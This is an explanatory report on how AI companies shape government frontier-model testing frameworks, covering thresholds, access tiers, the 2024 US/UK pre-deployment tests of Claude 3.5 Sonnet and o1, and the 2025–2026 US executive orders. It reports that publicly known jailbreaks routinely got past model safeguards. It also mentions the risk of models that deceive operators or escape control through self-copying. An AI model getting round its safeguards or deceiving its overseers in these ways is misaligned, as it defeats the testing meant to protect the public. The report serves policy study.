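# Industry influence on government AI safety testing: how frameworks are made, weakened and dropped

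## What a government AI testing framework contains and how companies can shape it

Government AI safety testing checks frontier AI models for capabilities that could do serious harm, and is done by a public body or under public rules. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have each worked on testing schemes. Several later scaled back, replaced, kept secret or dropped their schemes. Some of these changes had causes other than pressure from the companies that build the models, though that is the obvious explanation. Companies have pressed for stricter rules as well as weaker ones.

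Testing may be voluntary, or it may be mandatory, with a legal penalty for developers that refuse. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to give CAISI voluntary access to models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

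### The parts of a framework

A testing framework is the set of rules that sets out which models a government or outside body examines, when it examines them, what dangers it looks for, what access it gets and what consequences follow.

A testing framework first has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers can set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which a developer knows before any testing. They can also set it by cost, the developer's revenue or tested capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, favors capability because it bears more directly on risk. However, a capability threshold requires someone to test a model to find out whether the testing rules apply to it.

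The tester may be a government institute, a private auditor or the developer itself. Self-testing is weak because the firm judging the danger is also racing to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors under public supervision, roughly as company accounts are audited. A government tester also needs some independence from politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI staff were reporting informally to a White House office in November 2026, which raised doubts about their independence.

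A framework also specifies which dangers to test for. CAISI looks mainly at cyberattacks and at biological and chemical weapons. A model that deceives its own operators could pass a framework limited to those dangers, however good the testers were.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides testers' access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, a tester can only put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and white-box access adds the rest, including the ability to retrain the model. Information includes the training data and the company's own test results. Time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days; UK AISI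 and the testing organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but leaves the word vague, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels to define it. The version of the model that testers get also matters. Developers often give CAISI one with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, which lets evaluators see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

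When a model is tested determines how the findings can be used. Pre-deployment testing, done before release, can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. Testing after release can only limit the damage, although it does catch changes that developers make to a model already in use. Developers keep some models for internal work and never release them, so a rule that takes effect at release will miss those models.

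Finally, a framework determines who sees the results and what happens after a bad one. Results may go to the public, to the government or only to the developer. Governments can also withhold the rules themselves. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary scheme, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A bad result may bar release, require the developer to fix the problem, or require nothing. Testing can still lead to fixes when nothing is required. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release that developers then corrected.

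### One model under four versions of a law

Northlight is an invented developer, and Heron is its invented model. In this example, the law covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It gives a public institute 30 working days with the model before release and forbids release if the institute finds the model can break into well-defended computer networks.

Northlight used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train Heron. Heron can break into such networks, but only with the right supporting software, which the institute's staff need 15 working days to build. Under the current law, they find the problem at the end of the third week, and Heron is not released.

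If the compute threshold is raised to 3 × 10²⁶, Heron falls below it and the institute never receives the model. Every other clause stays in place, including the ban on release, but the ban has no model to apply to. Northlight could also avoid testing without the amendment if its engineers learned to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, because that model would fall below the old threshold.

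Cutting the review window from 30 days to five would also weaken the framework, even if the threshold stayed the same. If the institute got Heron, ran the tests it had ready and found nothing, the result would arguably be worse than no test, because Northlight could truthfully announce that a government institute had examined Heron and found no dangerous capability. Charnock and colleagues call this kind of miss a false negative. One of their remedies is longer access, which gives testers time to design methods for the specific model.

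The framework could instead keep the threshold and the window but replace the ban with a duty to take the institute's findings into account. If the institute then found the danger on day 15 and told Northlight, Northlight could take the finding into account and still release Heron on day 31.

In each of these versions, the law is still in force, the institute keeps its budget, and a minister can still say that the country tests frontier AI. A change from 30 days to five is less likely to make the news than a repeal, because it may be in a technical annex that few people outside the industry read.

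### Why testers depend on developers

Before release, a frontier model runs only on computers that its developer controls. Under a voluntary regime, no law requires the developer to give outsiders access, so the developer decides how much of the model they see. A tester who antagonizes the developer may also worry about losing access to the next model.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit testers' access. Charnock and colleagues note that testers with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around a model's safeguards, and that supervising them takes staff time. They think technical and legal precautions can probably address most of these problems. But when a company says it can offer only five days, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether it is protecting its secrets or trying to avoid delaying a launch.

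*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new model designs. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, and those ties can make them difficult to hire. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic equity to become director of CAISI and lost the post after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to a *Washington Post* account cited by Tom's Hardware.

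According to the legal study *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a sector is more prone to capture when innovation is fast, firms know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated. AI is one of the study's prime examples.

### Regulatory capture and ordinary participation

The idea of capture owes most to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation mainly benefits the industry. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

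Stigler was mostly thinking of industries that want regulation. A state can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and enforce prices, and he expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. One of his cases shows how much a single number in a rule can matter. Around 1930, American railways were losing freight to trucks, and state weight limits were one way they fought back. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

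Later scholars often start from the definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which says capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, whether in the text of the law or in its application. Capture is weak if the public still benefits from having the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped or replaced entirely. The book also describes corrosive capture, in which firms make rules or enforcement less strict than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. Heron's five-day window would fit that description if Northlight had brought it about. A testing law so expensive that only Northlight could afford to comply would be the kind of capture Stigler described.

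When commentators on AI criticize industry influence, they usually mean that big firms want heavy rules to shut out small ones, according to Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Most of the policy experts the researchers interviewed worried more about weak rules or none.

Some industry influence benefits the public and is not capture. Wei and colleagues call industry participation inevitable and often desirable, especially where companies have the technical knowledge. Suppose Northlight shows the institute that its hacking test wrongly classifies ordinary software repair as an attack, and the institute corrects the test. Northlight has then changed how the government regulates it, to the public's benefit.

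The public interest still has to be defined, and there is no formula for that. Daniel Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking to the statutes a legislature has passed, so that capture means policy serves the industry's interests instead of the statute's purposes. This works well enough for mandatory testing, but a voluntary scheme like CAISI's offers no such standard, because CAISI had no permanent legal basis in May 2026. The nearest substitute is probably the purpose the government announced when it set up the scheme.

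### Channels of influence

Companies can reach a testing framework by several routes.

- Direct lobbying: Company staff or hired lobbyists meet legislators and officials and ask for what they want. Public registers may record who paid and on which bill, but seldom what anyone said in the room.
- Consultation and drafting: Governments publish proposals and invite comments, and officials sometimes work out the text together with the companies. A company can supply wording here, or send in more technical material than officials can digest, which Wei and colleagues call information overload.
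- Control of access: A developer that decides how long testers have a model, and in what form, is setting part of the framework itself. It need not ask a legislature for anything.
- Movement of staff: An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, and one who came from a company may share its assumptions. Carpenter and Moss recall a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left, just over a year later, to become a vice-president of a regulated firm.
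- Campaign money: Companies, their executives or groups they fund can spend on elections. An essay on Stigler in ProMarket (2021) explains why this favours producers: a small group of firms can organise to lobby, pay for campaigns and offer jobs to retired politicians far more easily than millions of consumers can.
- Threats to withhold products or leave: A company can warn that a strict rule will keep its models out of the country or move its offices elsewhere. Carpenter and Moss describe a related mechanism, in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their own study as less relevant to the United States, and a small market probably has more to fear from them than a large one.

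Public consultation is the best-documented way for companies to influence a framework. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments from 40 US federal files on AI, each opened for a proposed rule or a request for information, and counts the sources each comment cited. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length, which is not what we would expect if companies were winning by swamping officials with evidence. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, so companies may be leaving that work to the associations that represent them. The paper finds little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, counting citations cannot show which comments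 changed a rule, and the study does not cover what companies say in private meetings.

### What counts as proof

Suppose Northlight's lobbyists visit a ministry, and two months later the ministry shortens the review window. That sequence doesn't show that the lobbying caused the change. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, explains why. Influence is the difference between what the regulator did and what it would have done without the lobbying, which nobody can observe even when the lobbying itself is visible.

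A claim that companies changed a testing scheme therefore needs evidence of a documented request and a later change that matches it, along with a fair assessment of other explanations.

The request should be on record, in a letter, a consultation response, a public statement or reliable reporting of a meeting. The change should closely match the request. If Northlight asked for five days and the ministry chose five days, that is much stronger evidence than if Northlight asked for lighter regulation and eventually got some. A polite reply doesn't count as a change. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The request also has to come before the change, and preferably before the government had announced its plans.

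Checking explanations other than industry influence takes the most work. A new party may have won office on a promise to scrap its predecessor's rules. Security officials may want test results kept secret because a detailed account of how a model helps to build a weapon would help somebody build one. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers already withhold some details for this reason. A foreign government may threaten tariffs over rules that burden its companies, but those companies may have asked for the threat, so industry influence can still be part of the explanation. Or the science may be immature, and officials who cannot specify a reliable test have a decent reason not to require one.

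If the first three supports hold but a strong rival explanation remains, we can conclude only that company pressure may have contributed. Evidence that a company had a motive and benefited does not establish even that. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer predicted.

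Proving capture requires more than showing that companies caused a change. It also requires an account of the public interest that is open to challenge, and evidence that policy moved away from that interest. Coglianese observes that if companies talk a regulator out of a rule whose costs far exceed its benefits, the public may have lost nothing.

A standard this strict will miss some real cases, because much lobbying leaves no public trace. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring evidence of intent, as they do, may lead scholars to find too little capture, but they think scholars far more often find too much.

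## The first US federal testing scheme, 2023 to 2025

The first US scheme legally required developers of the largest models to report their own safety tests to the Commerce Department. Two developers also voluntarily agreed to let a government institute test their models before release. President Trump cancelled the reporting requirement in January 2025. The testing agreements stayed in place, and the government renamed the institute.

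### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments. The first was to red-team their models, which means having testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), the companies promised to use both internal and outside testers, and to look for misuse, risks to society and national security dangers such as biological and cyber attacks.

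The commitments were not binding, and companies kept them unevenly. They also applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, as JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* notes, so they did not cover products already on sale. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

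### Executive Order 14110

Three months later, President Biden signed a partly binding order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could escape human control through deception. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

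Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little under 12 days. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum, but the government would still have learned from the cluster rule who could train a covered model.

Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests along with any fixes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until the guidance was ready, developers were to report whatever tests they had done on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves.

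The reporting section was much weaker than a mandatory testing regime. It required companies to report the results of their own tests but did not require them to run those tests, and it did not give officials access to the model or the power to stop a release. A developer that had tested very little could comply by submitting a very short report.

The scheme was weak partly because of its legal basis. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. The act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department argued that arms makers were already building AI into aircraft and missile launchers, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy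 could do with them. That is a reasonable argument for collecting information, but it would be much harder to use it to justify licensing models. Companies that wilfully refused to report could face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the fine is trivial for a company that can afford a 10²⁶-operation training run.

Relying on an old law also meant that Biden did not need Congress. His successor would not need Congress to undo the order either.

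The mandatory part of the scheme operated at least once. Commerce had 90 days to start collecting reports, and on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to.

### The institute and its agreements

The order directed NIST to write guidance and test methods, and Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of that work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* dates its formal establishment to February 2024. The institute was supported by a consortium that had more than 200 members at launch, including Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as universities and civil society groups. Companies that the institute might one day test were therefore helping to work out how testing should be done. NIST could hardly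 have left them out, because they had so much of the expertise.

The institute was small, with around a tenth of the £100 million in public funding that its British counterpart had, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements in collaboration with UK AISI. The announcement presented this work as building on the executive order and the 2023 commitments, but the access came from the agreements, not from the order's reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements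 did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

In October Biden issued a national security memorandum directing the institute to safety-test new frontier models and work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. According to NIST, the institute also chaired a taskforce called TRAINS, which brought in the Defense Department, ten national laboratories and other federal bodies for joint testing. By the end of 2024 the institute had access to two leading developers and could call on some of the government's best specialists.

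### The joint tests with the United Kingdom

That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They examined both models' abilities in biology, hacking, software development and improving other AI systems. For Sonnet, they also tried to get past the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests.

In the hacking tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and a set of tools, ran each command it proposed on an isolated computer, returned the result and waited for the next command. For o1, the American staff used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions and allowed ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 45% of the challenges in at least one of the ten attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%.

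The main scores in the table come from the institutes' two public summaries, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
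| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are small. The difference between Sonnet's 32.5% and the 35% it was compared with is one challenge out of 40 (13 solved against 14), and the standard error on a score of 35% is about 7.5 percentage points. The clearest sign of a new capability was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models could.

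Some of the numbers are also less reliable than they appear. The o1 summary gives 36% for the British apprentice-level challenges, but the full technical report gives 46%, which would make o1 level with the best comparison model. On the machine-learning tasks, the best comparison score in the o1 exercise was 49%, even though the upgraded Sonnet was one of the comparison models and had scored 57% on tasks from the same benchmark a month earlier. Either the testers left Sonnet out of that comparison, or the result depends heavily on the software they build around a model.

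The American institute published its biology findings, but the British one withheld its own. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice research questions. When it had bioinformatics tools, though, it did better than the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.

The safeguard results were the most worrying. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) defeated the built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. The institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness.

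Both summaries say that the testers' access was limited, but neither gives the number of days. The Sonnet technical report dates the tested version to 10 October and the public release to 22 October. If the first date is right, the institutes had that version for at most 12 days before its release, though they may have seen earlier versions. In the same report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that users with more time would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards.

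The testers had an additional problem with o1 because they received an early version that lacked some of the planned safeguards and often failed to use tools properly. They had to adapt their own software and run the tests again. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledge in the o1 report that a better-optimised version might have scored higher on many of the tests.

Both companies saw the initial findings before release. The public saw the Sonnet results four weeks after launch and the o1 results 13 days after launch. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in the safety document it published with o1 but left out the results. Both technical reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the findings as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate to release. The disclaimer was probably wise, since the institutes had tested a narrow set of abilities in a short time. It also meant that no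 result, however bad, would have amounted to official advice against a launch.

### The unfinished rule and the repeal

While the institute was preparing these tests, Commerce tried to turn its one-off survey into a permanent system. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, would require developers to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including runs planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions about security and red-team results. Commerce would keep the answers confidential.

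The reporting burden was light. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time per quarter. All or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold.

Some commenters objected anyway. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds. As the Heron example showed, this is a fair technical criticism.

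The comment period closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election. In mid-November the rule was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Commerce never finished the rule. Federal rules often take more than four months, so the lack of time is enough to explain this, and nothing on record shows that companies persuaded Commerce to stall.

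Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*).

The institute stayed open, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models. It also gained new work, such as assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

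### The red-teaming report that nobody published

In October 2024 NIST helped to run a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where outside researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. Wired reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. The participants wrote up the results, but the report did not come out before Trump took office or afterwards.

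One of them confirmed this in a 2025 blog post, *unofficial publication*, which notes that the date was January 2025 and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the findings were withheld to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

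If those sources are right, officials in the outgoing Biden administration censored themselves, holding the report back because they expected their successors to dislike it. Fear of Trump may not be the whole explanation, because a former NIST employee said that getting similar studies out had been very difficult even under Biden. The companies whose systems the researchers broke into had an obvious motive to keep the results quiet, but nobody in the published accounts has named a company that asked for the report to be withheld.

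The new administration may not have objected to the exercise itself, since its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for much the same kind of red-teaming. But the plan also called for removing terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from NIST's risk framework, which the exercise had used. This suggests that the officials were right to expect trouble over at least part of the report.

### Did the industry kill the order?

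Parts of the industry wanted the order changed or revoked. On the day Biden signed it, NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, called it a wish list of red tape that would keep new competitors out. All three companies had made the voluntary commitments that July. A few days later, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed a letter to Biden with other investors and technologists. They warned that the order's definitions could restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

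In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz announced that they were backing Trump and would donate to support him. AI policy was one of their reasons, along with cryptocurrency rules and taxes. The order's repeal followed their public complaint and their donations, but the dates do not fit the idea that the donations bought it. Trump had promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order on his first day, and the Republican platform, which repeated the promise, was already public when the two investors announced their support. Horowitz later said that he would also donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris.

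The platform justified repeal by saying that the order hindered innovation, as the trade groups had been saying, and that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The order did contain long passages on equity and civil rights, which Republicans had their own reasons to dislike. Trump rescinded it in the same document as dozens of other Biden actions unrelated to AI. A Republican president would probably have cancelled the order even without donations from technology investors.

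Elon Musk helped pay for Trump's campaign and owned an AI company, xAI, but his donations are poor evidence that the AI industry wanted less testing. He had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, as TIME observed just before the inauguration.

Industry pressure may have helped supply the argument about innovation and made Trump's promise to repeal the order more attractive to donors. Investors could more directly influence what replaced the order. Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and hired Sriram Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz as a senior AI policy adviser. Those appointments came after the promise, so they cannot explain it.

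### Why the voluntary agreements survived

The simplest explanation for why the testing agreements outlasted the reporting duty is that they had a different legal basis. The duty depended on the executive order and ended when the order was rescinded. The agreements were between the institute and two companies, so rescinding the order did not cancel them.

The administration could still have closed the institute, and many Republicans were hostile to it, but leading companies wanted to keep it. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, trade groups, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, urged Congress to make the institute permanent by law. In March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute and build on the existing agreements. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the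 government, perhaps through a "reimagined" institute, and wanted relief from state AI laws for participating companies in return.

These requests came before the June 2025 decision and match it fairly well, so they are better evidence of company influence than anything connected with the repeal. In this case, the companies were asking for government testing to continue. But Congress did not pass the permanent authorisation, and the administration had its own reasons to keep the institute. It wanted to know what American and Chinese models could do, and voluntary testing let it find out without issuing a regulation.

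Voluntary government testing is useful to companies because government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private red teams lack, and may find a problem before customers or criminals do. A developer can also tell customers and legislators that the government has examined its model, even if the report carries a disclaimer. Developers can offer to take part in exchange for exemption from state rules, as OpenAI did in its proposal. Because the testing is voluntary, a company can also withdraw if it dislikes how the testing is going.

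Critics of the mandatory half had more reason to worry about what might come later than about the work of complying. A government that collects test results under a defence law could lower the threshold or ask Congress for the power to act on what it learns. The paperwork took two weeks a quarter, far less work than preparing a model for government testers and supporting them during the tests, so it does not explain why the mandatory half attracted more opposition.

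The reporting duty covered every developer above the threshold, an advantage the agreements lacked. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements only in 2026. After the repeal, no federal rule required them to tell the government what their own safety tests had found.

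## The US executive order called off in May 2026 and signed in June

In spring 2026 the Trump administration, which had cancelled Biden's reporting rule 16 months earlier, drafted its own testing scheme. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony, and signed an almost identical order on 2 June. The main difference was that the government could have a model for up to 30 days instead of 90, though some companies had asked for 14.

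### From Mythos to the May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Hackers could have used it to exploit those flaws, so Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to a small group of partners, who could repair their own systems first. *Trump signs order designed to give government early look at powerful AI* (Duncan and Zakrzewski, 2026) describes a scramble inside the administration over how to respond.

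Trump's advisers fell into three camps, according to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, put innovation first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look at new models. Outside the White House, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to make testing compulsory.

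E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reports that the administration floated a compulsory review early in May and then backed away from it. Officials settled on a voluntary scheme after weeks of discussion in which technology companies had a large say. On 19 May they began briefing the industry on the draft order.

Three people told Politico that industry officials had pushed for 14 days instead of 90, according to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). One person also said that industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The draft gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, the final say over which models the scheme covered. But we don't know whether industry officials asked for this before that clause was written, so the request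 may not have led to it.

### Who persuaded Trump to cancel

Officials had briefed Sacks on the draft that week. He told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter window. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. That night Sacks began to raise objections, and on Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling even his own staff. A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that the call "derailed" the order. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington.

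The press accounts agree about Sacks but not about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Semafor credits all three with persuading the White House, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), opens by saying that calls from all three helped change his mind.

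Musk replied that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign it. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Meta also said Zuckerberg's call came after the decision.

The Post's chronology gives these denials some support. It puts the Musk and Zuckerberg calls on Thursday afternoon, but Politico reports that Trump told reporters about the postponement that morning. If both times are right, the two men could at most have reinforced a decision Trump had already announced. Axios puts the calls earlier, which would contradict the denials, but it does not report what either man said. The evidence against Sacks is much stronger because several outlets had sources for his call, and he did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

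Trump said publicly that he called off the order because the United States was leading China in AI and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks had just made the same argument to him, so the race with China is hard to treat as a cause separate from Sacks' influence. But Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios' sources said that he "just hates regulation", and he had already cancelled Executive Order 14110.

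Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because some chief executives could not attend the signing ceremony at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all planning to send someone more junior. This might explain why the ceremony was postponed, but it does not explain why the window was shorter by the time Trump signed the order.

The industry was also divided. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI's lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the order. The Politico story behind that claim is slightly weaker. It describes OpenAI as supportive of the order's outline and quotes Lehane from the week before, speaking generally about working with the government on safety. But one of Semafor's sources also said that OpenAI supported the order, so the cancellation went against the wishes of at least one leading developer.

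### Sacks's argument that voluntary review would become compulsory

Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government and that a formal review would slow them down. He also warned that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice, with companies waiting for approval before each release, and that a future administration could abuse it.

*Silicon override* reports that when Sacks said the scheme would delay small updates to existing models, the officials who had drafted the order pointed out that 90 days was a maximum and said minor updates would not have to wait. They also responded to the concern about abuse by a later president, saying that the order would not bind future administrations anyway.

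That second reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the law allowed it, a later president could impose compulsory testing whether or not Trump signed anything. But it would be easier to do if a benchmark had already been built, testers had been trained and companies were used to handing over their models.

Sacks also had a point about the pressure developers already faced. Earlier in 2026 the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The Congressional Research Service notes that by July the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that saw this might well hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

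Cancelling the order would not have removed that pressure. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that without a formal process the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms it set case by case. They accept that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one, and that a 90-day wait is a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but they think the security benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

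### What Trump signed

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, began working to revive the order. On 1 June Trump worked out a compromise at a meeting with Bessent, Cairncross and Hegseth, which Sacks joined by phone. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June.

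Most of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 covers the testing scheme, which it gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design. The section does not mention CAISI, although it lists CAISI's parent agency, NIST, among the bodies to consult.

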